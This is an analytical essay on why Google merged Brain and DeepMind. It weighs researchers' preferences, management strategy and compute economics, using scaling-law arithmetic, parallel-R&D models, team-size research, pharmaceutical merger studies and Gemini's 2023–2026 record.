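Brain had something like that guarantee. Shawn Wang, a host of Latent Space, asked Dean about a former colleague's view that everyone at Brain had a compute quota, while OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one project. Dean said he somewhat agreed.

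The company may not need to keep up the pressure for long. *A Change Would Do You Good*, by Brandts and Cooper, describes an experiment in which people earned more if they all worked hard. Groups usually got stuck at low effort. Raising the rewards for coordinating got them to work harder, and small increases worked as well as large ones. When the experimenters later cut the rewards, behaviour hardly changed. Their follow-up, *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, found that messages from a manager worked better than changes in incentives. The best messages asked for high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain and implied that the workers were well paid.

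In those experiments, people moved to an outcome that was better for all of them. Ann and Bob would be moving to a worse one, so they would have more reason to try to go back, but they would have to do so together.

The numbers in the game are invented, and different ones can give the opposite result. Suppose the large project is worth 4 to each person if both join, but still only 2 to someone who joins alone. Two small projects are still stable, because anyone who switches alone drops from 3 to 2. Ann and Bob are now stuck in small projects when both would rather be in the large one, so a merger ordered from the top can still be one that researchers want. Dean describes Gemini in roughly this way.

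### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The table lists what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Evidence | Researchers' preferences | Management strategy | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks first | Researchers who don't run groups, before leaders have a plan | Executives, with most staff learning late | People who plan training runs or allocate chips |
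| Timing | After researchers ask for it or leave for bigger projects | After a rival's launch or a missed deadline | After a jump in the cost of a competitive model |
| What the company combines | The groups whose researchers want it | Groups that leaders want to direct, even if they use little compute | Projects that need the same chips, with other research left alone |
| Choice between large and small projects with equal pay and compute | Most choose the large project | Many choose small projects, but the company merges them anyway | Many choose small projects, but the company can't afford to equip them all |
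| Where people go when they leave | Larger, more centrally directed projects | Places with more freedom | Places with more compute for their own work |
| Pay | Little or no extra pay for joining the large project | Extra pay to make up for lost freedom | Less extra pay where the job comes with more compute |
| If compute becomes plentiful | Groups stay merged because researchers like it | Groups stay merged because leaders want control | Companies allow more separate projects |

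Some of the evidence fits more than one explanation. Nolan reported that the August 2026 reorganisation followed both late models and the loss of prominent researchers. Executives may have wanted more control because of the delays, or they may have hoped to stop the departures. Pichai said in 2024 that combining Google's machine learning infrastructure teams had allowed "faster decisions, smarter compute allocation", which is both a management reason and an economic one. The explanations can also work together, since expensive compute gives managers a reason to take control and researchers a reason to accept it.

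A free choice between large and small projects, with the same pay and compute, would be the best evidence of what researchers want. Companies rarely offer this choice. Job moves are the closest substitute, but a researcher who changes employer usually gets a new salary, a new boss and a different amount of compute all at once.

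## When one large project beats several smaller ones

If a company splits its chips between two AI projects, neither can train as large a model as one project with all the chips could. This is the economic case for merging the projects, and it gives managers and researchers the same reason to want one big project. How strong the case is depends on how much better a model gets with twice the compute, and on what the company loses by having no second attempt.

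### What extra compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. Companies rely on these formulas to choose the size of a very large model in advance, because they can usually afford to train it only once.

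The best-known scaling law came from DeepMind, a year before the merger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Their sum is the reducible loss, which more compute can lower. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data.

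Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a bigger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a company with more compute should increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher, on more text with the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

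The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones implied about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and DeepMind had rounded the published constants too heavily.

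To see what a split costs, suppose that a company always chooses the best mix of model size and text for its budget, C. The best N then grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), so the second term of the formula shrinks in proportion to C^(−k), where

k = αβ/(α + β)

The third term shrinks at the same rate. Halving the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 2^k. The table gives the result for the two sets of constants above and for a third set from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the formula to training runs on a different collection of web text.

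| Published fit | α | β | k | Rise in reducible loss when compute halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 11.3% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 13.0% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 13.2% |

With the corrected constants, halving Chinchilla's compute raises its predicted total loss by only 1%, from about 1.97 to about 1.99, because most of that loss is irreducible.

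Gopher's predicted loss is only 2.00, so a Chinchilla trained with half the compute would lose about four-fifths of its lead over Gopher. With its full lead, Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on the exam. Halving the compute also puts a company months behind. If the compute behind notable models grows by a factor of 4.4 each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then half of today's amount is what a comparable company was using between five and six months ago. A company that always splits its compute in two stays about that far behind an equally rich rival that doesn't.

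Companies no longer follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Companies also pay to run the model each time someone uses it, so many now train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends. This doesn't change the arithmetic much, because at any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the corrected constants still give a rise of about 13% when the compute halves.

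More seriously, the formula's predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the compute used to fit it, as *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found. One of DeepMind's main sets of experiments stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/30,000 of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The formula also ignores post-training, which now greatly affects how useful a model is. So 11 to 13% is a reasonable guide to how much a split hurts, but it isn't reliable enough to base a budget on.

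### Costs that two projects pay twice

The formula assumes that all the compute goes into the final training run. But each project also needs people to collect and clean data, people to keep thousands of chips working together, and many experiments. Oriol Vinyals cited the data and infrastructure teams as a reason for pooling the work on Gemini, according to The Transcript Desk.

Splitting compute between projects can do much more harm when each project needs a fixed amount for experiments. Suppose that a company has 100 units of compute and that any project has to use 40 on experiments before its final run. A single project has 60 left for the run, while two projects with 50 units each have only 10 left, a sixth as much. With the corrected constants, the reducible loss of each smaller project is 38% higher, compared with 13% if halving the compute were the only effect. These compute figures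 are invented, but Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, which suggests that the real fixed amounts can be large too. Two groups in the same company can avoid some of the duplication by sharing their data, software and experimental results.

One very good model can also improve cheaper ones through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Vinyals said that Google had been doing this generation after generation, and that, depending on the version, the small, cheap Gemini Flash beats the previous generation's larger Pro. Distillation makes a single big training run more valuable because Google can build several products from it.

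But distillation can combine models that started out separate. Vinyals described an early project at Brain in which the team trained 50 image models on 300 million pictures, each specialising in a subject such as cars or wild animals. The team then distilled them into one model, which was much more accurate than any single model trained directly on the pictures. Separate efforts aren't always wasted, even when a company wants only one model in the end.

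### What a second attempt is worth

The classic argument for funding more than one project with the same goal comes from military aircraft. In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson was studying the US Air Force's habit of funding rival designs for the same weapon. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the example Nelson published in 1961.

The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that it turns out to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. With two prototypes, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The expected costs are:

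One prototype: $10m + 0.4 × $50m + 0.6 × $100m = $90m

Two prototypes: $20m + 0.64 × $50m + 0.36 × $100m = $88m

The second prototype saves more than it costs, and it also cuts the expected time from 58 months to 50.8. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are better than two.

Suppose two independent AI projects each have a 40% chance of producing a leading model. The company then has a 64% chance of getting at least one, so a merged project needs more than a 64% chance of success to improve the company's odds. Doubling the compute would have to make success more than 1.6 times as likely as it is for each separate project.

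Whether one large project beats two smaller ones depends on the competition. If rivals are training with twice as much compute as each small project has, a 40% chance of success for each is probably too generous. If the chance is 10% each, the second project adds only 9 percentage points, for a 19% chance of at least one success. A merged project that can match its rivals' compute should easily beat that.

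It is also worth less when both attempts are likely to fail for the same reason. Let *r* be the correlation between the two results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the projects always succeed or fail together. With a 40% chance each, the chance of at least one success is:

0.64 − 0.24*r*

Suppose two smaller projects each have a 40% chance of success. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%, so a merged project needs a better chance than that to be the better choice. If the correlation is 1, the merged project only has to beat 40%, because the two projects succeed or fail together and the second adds nothing.

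Google's two projects, Gopher and PaLM, were probably quite strongly correlated, since both were huge transformers trained on too little text for their size. Competing groups often know about the same options. Dasgupta and Maskin observe in *The simple economics of research portfolios* that when a scientific problem is "in the air", so are its possible solutions. Comanor and Scherer (2011) add in *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Market* that a company running several projects may favour the same broad approach in all of them, which lowers the return on each.

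Another option, which Scherer criticised Nelson for leaving out, is to try one approach at a time. If the Air Force builds a single prototype, starts again if it is poor, and stops after three, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than with any number of simultaneous prototypes, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Universities often work this way because they are short of money and can wait, while an AI company that is behind its rivals usually can't.

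In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson recommended parallel projects when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. In AI, the closest thing to a prototype is a small training run, which is cheap compared with the final run. A company could therefore let several groups test different ideas at small scale and then put nearly all its compute behind the best one. DuPont did something similar in the 1930s in the search that led to nylon, when it made 81 compounds and took five into further experiments.

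Chinchilla came from hundreds of small training runs, which revealed a mistake in how larger models were being trained. A single large project can still run experiments like these, but only if its leaders set aside compute and people for them.

### Do small teams have better ideas?

A merger could also change the kind of research people do. The best-known evidence is from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in *Nature* in 2019. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and gave each one a disruption score. For papers, the score is:

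(F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper scores 1 if it completely replaces its references in later citations, and −1 if later papers always cite it along with them.

Small teams scored higher on disruption. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reported that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so differences between scientists don't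 explain most of it. Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, that funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, mostly unconnected projects.

Other researchers soon questioned the score. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for the growth of reference lists and found that larger teams were very slightly more disruptive. The difference between papers with 2 authors and papers with 25 was so small that they called it noise. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's group had counted citations for only five years. Small teams' ideas take longer to catch on, and their advantage reappeared when citations were counted for ten years or more.

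The latest study, Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), contradicts the finding that small teams are more disruptive. Using about 60 million publications, Huang and Xie traced that finding to the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more works, and the longer the list, the more likely a later paper is to cite something on it, which lowers the disruption score even if the research is just as original. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists matched those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size. This held however long they counted citations, from 2 years to 30, so Lin's reply is not enough to defend the original finding. They also designed a score that considers one reference at a time, which was better at identifying prize-winning papers and also favoured larger teams.

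The claim that big teams can't produce new ideas looks much weaker than it did in 2019, and it never fit AI well. Engineering and computing were exceptions in the 2017 analysis, probably because its data covered journals and these fields publish mainly at conferences. Liang and colleagues used AI conference papers and found that those from industry were about 42% more disruptive on average than those from universities, though they used the kind of score that Huang and Xie criticise. All these studies also count the names on a paper rather than the people in the lab, and a merged lab with 5,000 people can still publish papers by three of them.

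AI may soon change how many people a project needs. In *AI and the Research Team* (2026), Fourie models a lab in which AI makes research cheaper, so the lab does more of it, but AI also takes over work that people used to do. Teams grow at first, then shrink once AI can do nearly all of the tasks, typically about 91%. Fourie's central forecast is that team size will peak in 2028 in fields such as theoretical computer science, where almost all the work happens on paper or a screen. There is no effect in the data up to the end of 2025, but few researchers were using AI agents before then. If Fourie is right, companies will have less reason to pool researchers but just as much reason to pool chips.

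### What happened after drug companies merged

Drug companies offer a larger sample of mergers than AI does. The economists Haucap and Stiebale studied the companies' patents and research spending. After a merger, the combined company's innovation output fell by more than 30% on average, and competitors' output fell by 7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*. Haucap and Stiebale suggested that companies often buy rivals that are working on similar drugs, which would give them a reason to drop some of the projects.

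*An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation*, published by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, reports a large positive association between mergers and drugs reaching the market, whereas other studies find a decline. Drugs reaching the market are arguably a better measure than patents, because patients care more about new drugs. But a company may buy another because it has a drug that is nearly ready, in which case the expected launch led to the merger rather than the reverse.

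Comanor and Scherer worried about two mergers in 2009, Pfizer's with Wyeth and Merck's with Schering-Plough. The two merged companies together would have accounted for 51% of the drug industry's research spending in the United States. Few drug companies ran parallel projects of their own, so Comanor and Scherer thought the variety in research came from having many companies, and that mergers would destroy it.

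Google was unusual in having two rival groups, and merging them removed some of that variety. The 7% fall at rival drug companies has no clear parallel here, because OpenAI and Anthropic had as much reason to compete after April 2023 as before. Combining two half-sized training budgets also produces a better model, whereas combining two half-funded drug projects doesn't usually produce a better drug. The drug studies are therefore a reasonable warning that Google would cancel overlapping projects, but they are little help in predicting whether Gemini would be any good.

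### Gemini's record since 2023

The merged unit took more than two years to build a model that beat all its rivals. That model, Gemini 3, came out in November 2025, and OpenAI responded by declaring a "code red", as Google had done over ChatGPT three years earlier (Nolan).

The lead didn't last. In May 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the following month, but it missed that date, another in mid-July, and a third by August. Its strongest released model by then was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, wrote that Google had quietly cancelled 3.5 Pro, and put Google's chances of ever leading again at zero. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still testing the model.

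Three engineers at Google DeepMind blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One told Nolan that in mid-2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead on coding and on agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Nelson's argument is about this kind of mistake, since a wrong guess by leaders affects everything when a company has only one big project. A second group might have prioritized coding, but it might also have made the same guess, since it would have been watching the same rivals.

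Google recovered faster than almost anyone expected. On 30 September it released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users, its first model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, put Google back among the top three labs (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks after that release, Google followed with Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the company's overall index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). It also came second on the coding index, though Google had usually done badly at coding. This was less than three months after Kan and colleagues had ruled it out.

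By 18 November OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead again. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Neon is slightly better than Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon has also replaced Argon in the Gemini app.

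In about a year, Google went from first place to roughly eighth, back to first and then to third. Brain and DeepMind were one unit the whole time, so the merger can't explain the changes. The August reorganisation can't explain much of Gemini 4's success either, because Google said it had already started training the model by then. The new leaders may have made better decisions about how to finish it.

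Nobody knows how Google would have done with two separate groups, so the effect of the merger can't be measured directly. Comparing Google before and after 2023 wouldn't isolate the effect, because too much else changed at the same time. Google's compute grew, the whole company started treating AI as urgent, and competitors improved. Prominent researchers also left, some perhaps because of the merger and others for the chance to get rich at companies that were about to go public. Gemini's record does show that a merged lab can build the best model in the world, but that merging isn't enough to keep the lab ahead.

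### Pooling without merging

The scaling arithmetic favors one big training run, but separate groups can share one, as FAIR and Facebook's applied team shared their work on image recognition. Gemini may also have begun as a project shared between separate groups. Vinyals thought it had started in early 2023, and Hassabis described months of coordination before the April merger.

A merger makes it easier to choose between two model designs and decide who works on the model. It also makes it harder for either group to threaten to withdraw its chips, as a group with its own budget can. Jeff Dean called bringing Google Brain and DeepMind together "organizationally complicated", with one large team in London and another eight hours behind in California, but the merger left those teams where they were. Sundar Pichai was also already in charge of both groups, so he could have settled their disputes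 without merging them.

Merging the groups didn't secure their supply of chips either, because merged groups can pool only the compute that the rest of the company lets them have. Gemini still had to compete with Google Cloud for chips, and Kan and colleagues estimate that Google is selling more than 20% of the AI chips it ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main competitors.

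## The argument that researchers want larger teams

The argument that researchers' wishes bring about consolidation has four steps:

1. Many AI researchers want, above all, to work on the most capable systems.
2. Building those systems now takes pooled compute and a large team.
3. Good researchers are scarce, so companies have to give them what they want.
4. So researchers' wishes lead companies to merge their research groups.

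Mark Zuckerberg relied on part of this argument when he said that researchers join Meta partly for the number of chips they will each have. At Google, the people who led Gemini are the main ones making the argument, and they talk mostly about its second step.

### What the Gemini leads remember

In May 2026 Google recorded a conversation between four leaders of Gemini: Jeff Dean, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals. Their colleague Logan Kilpatrick asked how controversial it had been to merge the teams. Dean said he had been certain it was right and mentioned his memo, which he remembered as half a page long. He had objected to the split in compute and to Google's best ideas being spread across teams that didn't really work together, according to The Transcript Desk.

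Vinyals recalled that Google's products already used many separate machine learning models. He and his colleagues thought that one powerful model, given all the compute, would far surpass most of them. He found it exciting "to be given that amount of compute and responsibility". Shazeer preferred one unified team to five because a huge language model takes so many people and so much compute. Dean agreed and added that one definitive model was also better than five.

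Kavukcuoglu thought the work itself had changed. Ten years earlier, AI research had been more academic, and exploring mattered more than how the team was organised. Now each model was a major operation involving many researchers, and it no longer made sense to build several in parallel. But he was answering a leading question from a colleague, Kilpatrick, who had just suggested that AI research had become less like academic exploration and more like "building a focused operation". Kavukcuoglu took up Kilpatrick's phrase, so the exchange is poor evidence of whether anybody had doubts.

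In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean said the projects he had wanted to combine included DeepMind's Chinchilla and its Flamingo model, which handled images as well as text. He also remembered the memo as a full page long and said that it "worked".

Dean didn't say when he wrote the memo. DeepMind published Chinchilla in spring 2022, and Vinyals thought that work on Gemini began in early 2023, so the memo probably dates from between those two events. If Dean wrote it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he was asking for a joint project when Google had no emergency to respond to. A later memo would be much weaker evidence that the idea came from researchers, because he may have been reacting to the same shock as Sundar Pichai.

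Dean complained that Brain and DeepMind weren't really collaborating before the merger, but Hassabis remembered that period differently. In The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, an interview from July 2023, he said that the two groups had collaborated on many projects over the previous decade and that their cultures were more alike than the press had reported. Both men had reasons to emphasize what they did, since Hassabis was three months into joining the groups and wanted it to sound easy, and Dean was explaining why Google had needed to do it.

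It is also somewhat unclear who said what in Google's recorded conversation. The Transcript Desk prints one exchange twice, because the video opens with a clip from later on, and credits a joke about having twins first to Vinyals and then to Shazeer. The attribution to Dean is reliable because he told the story elsewhere, but the attributions to the other men are less certain.

Shazeer told Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that he had joined Google in 2000, 2012 and 2024, so he was away when the groups merged. If he did praise the unified team, his opinion is useful on how to build a large model but is little evidence of what Brain's staff wanted in April 2023.

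All four were also recalling a successful project, which may have biased their memories. This is less of a concern with Dean, who liked scale long before Gemini.

Judging by his history, Dean probably did want one big project in 2022. As an undergraduate in 1990, he wrote a thesis on training neural networks across 32 processors. He hoped 32 would be enough, but later worked out that he had needed about a million times more computing power. He has pushed for larger networks at Google since 2011.

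Hassabis may have been less happy with the result than his public remarks suggest. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* summarises a report in The Information, whose sources said that he disliked both the merger and Google's focus on making money from AI, and that he had considered leaving before the merger. This account is third-hand, and anonymous insiders can have their own reasons to talk. But Hassabis got the top job in the merged unit, so if even he had mixed feelings, the Gemini leads' approval is weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

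### Do researchers want the best models above all?

Shazeer's career fits the first step of the argument quite well. When he joined Google in 2000, he planned to stay for a while, save some money and then work on AI for as long as he liked. It hadn't occurred to him that he could do that at a big company. He came back in 2012 after happening to sit next to Dean and the early Brain team at lunch. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that predicting the next word had struck him as "the best problem in the world" because it is simple to state, there is almost unlimited text to learn from, and a system that did it well could do pretty much anything.

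So a problem and some clever colleagues attracted him, and a small team can offer both. Vinyals joined Brain around then and remembers having a great time when the whole team was squeezed into an office for 30 people. Researchers like these may have put up with a far bigger organisation because it was the only way to keep working on the same problem.

Economists have tried to measure how much scientists care about freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists with more than one job offer and found that employers who gave them more scientific freedom, such as permission to publish, offered lower pay.

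Stern found this only when he compared offers made to the same person. An example with invented numbers shows why. A strong biologist gets two offers of $100,000 from companies that let her publish and one of $110,000 from a company that doesn't. A weaker one gets one offer of $70,000 with permission to publish and two of $80,000 without it. Offers with and without permission both average $90,000, so permission seems to cost nothing, but each biologist would have to give up $10,000 a year to publish. The difference doesn't show up in the averages because the stronger biologist gets more of the offers that allow publishing.

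If AI researchers resemble Stern's biologists, many of them would want something in return for joining a large, directed project. However, Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann found in *A taste for science?* (2010) that scientists differ a good deal. They surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about their "taste for science", or how much they valued independence, publishing, recognition from other scientists and basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary, access to resources and work close to a finished product.

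That helps the argument more, since Google's researchers had all chosen industry. But the students were comparing universities with ordinary company jobs, whereas Brain let people publish freely and choose their topics, so it probably attracted many who would otherwise have stayed in a university. Both studies also came out before Google started Brain, when hardly anyone needed thousands of chips to do good research.

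Some people at Brain did want more than the freedom to choose their own topics. According to Modern Descartes, they were leaving in large part because Google was slow to use its own discoveries. They wanted someone to use what they had made, and some of them may have welcomed a boss who would push it out of the lab.

They may equally have wanted permission to launch their work, with no change in who chose the research. In the same essay, the writer complains that language model researchers were trying to work with "MBAs" (business managers) "breathing on their necks." Researchers could want managers both to release their finished projects and to stay out of their next ones.

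Google could also get research into products without a merger. Hassabis told The Verge that DeepMind had an applied team for this, which had worked with Google's product groups on hundreds of successful launches. One early project cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by nearly 30%. If Brain's problem was that nobody turned its discoveries into products, a team like that was a more direct solution than merging with DeepMind.

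Working on the most capable systems has also been hard on people. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by February 2025 Brin had sent staff a memo recommending 60-hour weeks as the "sweet spot" for productivity. A Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan in August 2026 that they had been working such weeks for a long time, because there was so much to do and everyone felt they had to catch up. The engineer also said that constant crunch time usually doesn't work well and that people burn out. Someone who very much wants to build the world's best model can still prefer a job with fewer hours and more say.

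### Wanting chips without wanting a bigger hierarchy

The second step combines compute and large teams. The need for compute is hard to dispute, because splitting chips between projects makes each model worse. According to Lichtenberg, Hassabis told Fortune's editor-in-chief that "even someone like Google" couldn't supply enough compute for two frontier projects at once. He also said it was "getting complicated having two groups".

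But Hassabis had once arranged to use Google's chips without joining its management hierarchy. He told The Verge that DeepMind's founders sold to Google in 2014 because they expected to need much more compute, and Google had more computers than anyone. Under the deal, DeepMind would keep pursuing general AI outside Google's own AI teams. The company was no longer formally independent, but its founders kept most of their independence in practice, and they were still asking for more autonomy in 2021. The deal is as good an example as any of what researchers choose when they have some bargaining power, and these founders chose Google's computers with as little of Google's management as possible.

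That arrangement became harder to maintain as models became more general. Dean told Latent Space that researchers once trained a separate model for each problem, such as reading street signs or recognising speech. Each model could have its own team. He now expects general models to beat specialised ones in most cases, and when everyone depends on the same model, they can't all get what they want from it. He said Google would love to train Gemini on data from 200 more languages, but that would displace other things, and the model might get worse at programming in Perl or at reasoning about images.

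Somebody has to settle such disputes, and this is the best reason to think that researchers who want a powerful shared model also need a common boss. The boss needs authority over what goes into the model, but not necessarily over the researchers' other work. A committee from both groups could have chosen Gemini's training data while Brain and DeepMind kept their other projects, though this arrangement might have been slower.

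Dean would also like future models to be more modular. He imagined a main model "knitted together" with separately built parts for health care, robotics or extra languages. Different teams could then build the parts, with less need to argue over a single mix of training data. If this works, sharing a model will be a weaker reason to have a single organisation.

AI agents may also weaken the case for large teams. Dean compared an ordinary software organisation, where 50 people need a hierarchy because they can't all talk to one another, with five people who each manage 50 agents and could communicate far more closely. He was speculating about software in general, but he had just spent several years running one of the largest AI projects in the world, and he found the smaller team appealing.

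### How much say researchers had

The third step is about bargaining power, which some researchers clearly had. Modern Descartes thought Google let Brain publish its discoveries partly because researchers could quit and take the knowledge with them anyway. After ChatGPT, people who understood large language models had even more power, because nobody else could credibly say what the models would be able to do. Researchers in other subjects had much less, because they were easy to replace and Google had already shown it was willing to lay people off.

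This difference affects what it would mean for researchers to get what they want. Suppose that a company has 100 researchers. Twenty are language model specialists who want a merger, and it would cost the company $10 million to lose any one of them. The other 80 want to stay separate, and losing one of those would cost $1 million. Suppose also that a quarter of the disappointed side will leave, whichever side that is:

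If the company merges: 20 departures × $1 million = $20 million

If it doesn't merge: 5 departures × $10 million = $50 million

The company merges to please researchers, although four-fifths of its researchers oppose the merger. With these numbers, the third step and the conclusion are both true, but saying that "researchers" wanted the merger would be quite misleading. The result also depends on who is hard to replace at the time. If losing a specialist had cost no more than losing any other researcher, staying separate would have cost the company $5 million and merging would have cost it $20 million, so it would have left the groups alone.

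Google's managers may have made a rough calculation of this kind in 2023, but they show little sign of it when they describe the decision. When The Verge's interviewer suggested that Pichai had simply told Hassabis about the merger, Hassabis said it was more of "a conversation between the leaders" of the relevant groups and Pichai. They discussed how mature the technology was, what it could do for Google's users, how research would have to change and how much compute it would take. He didn't mention asking the staff or worrying that they would leave. Most of the staff learned of the merger when Google announced it, so they can't have had much chance to object.

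Hassabis was a researcher too, and he seems to have had more influence than anyone except Pichai. Modern Descartes guessed either that he might have refused to approve the merger unless the new unit kept DeepMind's name, or that executives thought it was the stronger brand. If Hassabis had been thinking of leaving, Google had a good reason to offer him terms he could accept. But then it would have been bargaining to keep one man who had spent years trying to protect his lab's independence, which doesn't sound like giving researchers the larger team they had asked for.

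Companies can also keep scarce staff by paying them, which is usually simpler than reorganising to suit them. One engineer told Nolan that Google has paid some of its AI staff large retention bonuses. Other companies decide they can do without the researchers. After Uber got a new chief executive, it closed its AI lab, which Modern Descartes thought existed only for prestige.

Google DeepMind's staff have since tried to bargain as a group. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May some of the London staff began a campaign for a union, hoping to regain some of the influence they were losing. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service. The dispute is about how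 Google uses its models rather than how it organises its labs, but it shows that even some of the most sought-after researchers in the world couldn't count on Google to give them what they wanted.

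## The argument that management strategy drives consolidation

A simpler explanation is that executives merge research groups for their own reasons. On this account, they act after a shock, such as a rival's launch or a fall in profits, and present the merger as a way to work faster and build better products. The merger gives them more control over compute and over what people work on. At most, researchers' wishes constrain executives, who only have to avoid upsetting so many people that the merged group falls apart.

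The claims about shocks, announcements and control could all be true even if the conclusion were false, because executives might respond to a shock by doing what their researchers had wanted for years. So the argument needs evidence about motives as well as dates.

### What executives gain from a merger

The most obvious benefit of a merger is that it ends duplicated work. Brain and DeepMind were both training large language models by 2021. Sundar Pichai could have told one of them to stop, but each group's leader had reason to defend its project, and Pichai would have had trouble judging which was better. One head who knows both projects can close the weaker one and reassign its staff.

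A merger also simplifies decisions. When two groups disagree about chips, only someone in charge of both can settle the dispute. At Google that was Pichai, who also had to run Search, YouTube and the cloud business. Twenty such disputes a month, at half a day each, would take ten of his working days. After a merger, the head of the new unit can settle them.

A merger gives product teams a single supplier of models. In his April 2024 memo, Pichai promised them "single access points" for Google's models. One supplier is also easier to hold responsible, since two groups that each provide part of a late product can blame each other. But executives can no longer compare one group's progress with the other's. If Brain and DeepMind had both been training flagship models in the summer of 2026, Pichai would have had a better idea of whether a delay of several months was normal.

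Cost control, in the sense of spending less, is the weakest of these reasons at Google. In TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Mallaby, Demis Hassabis's biographer, said that Pichai takes on the bill for compute, which runs to tens and potentially hundreds of billions of dollars. A merger creates a single budget, which makes it easier to move money to whatever executives care about most. Google had also invested $400 million in Anthropic, which Modern Descartes took as a sign that executives were not relying entirely on their own researchers.

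### The alarm after ChatGPT

Google kept Brain and DeepMind apart for nine years, then merged them less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI.

Google had working chatbots in 2022 but held them back because they made things up, and executives worried about the company's reputation for reliable information. Hassabis later admitted to Mallaby that the public was far more tolerant of such mistakes than Google had expected. If so, Google's problem was at least partly a bad decision about when to release a product. Merging two research groups doesn't obviously fix that, though it did give one team the job of catching up.

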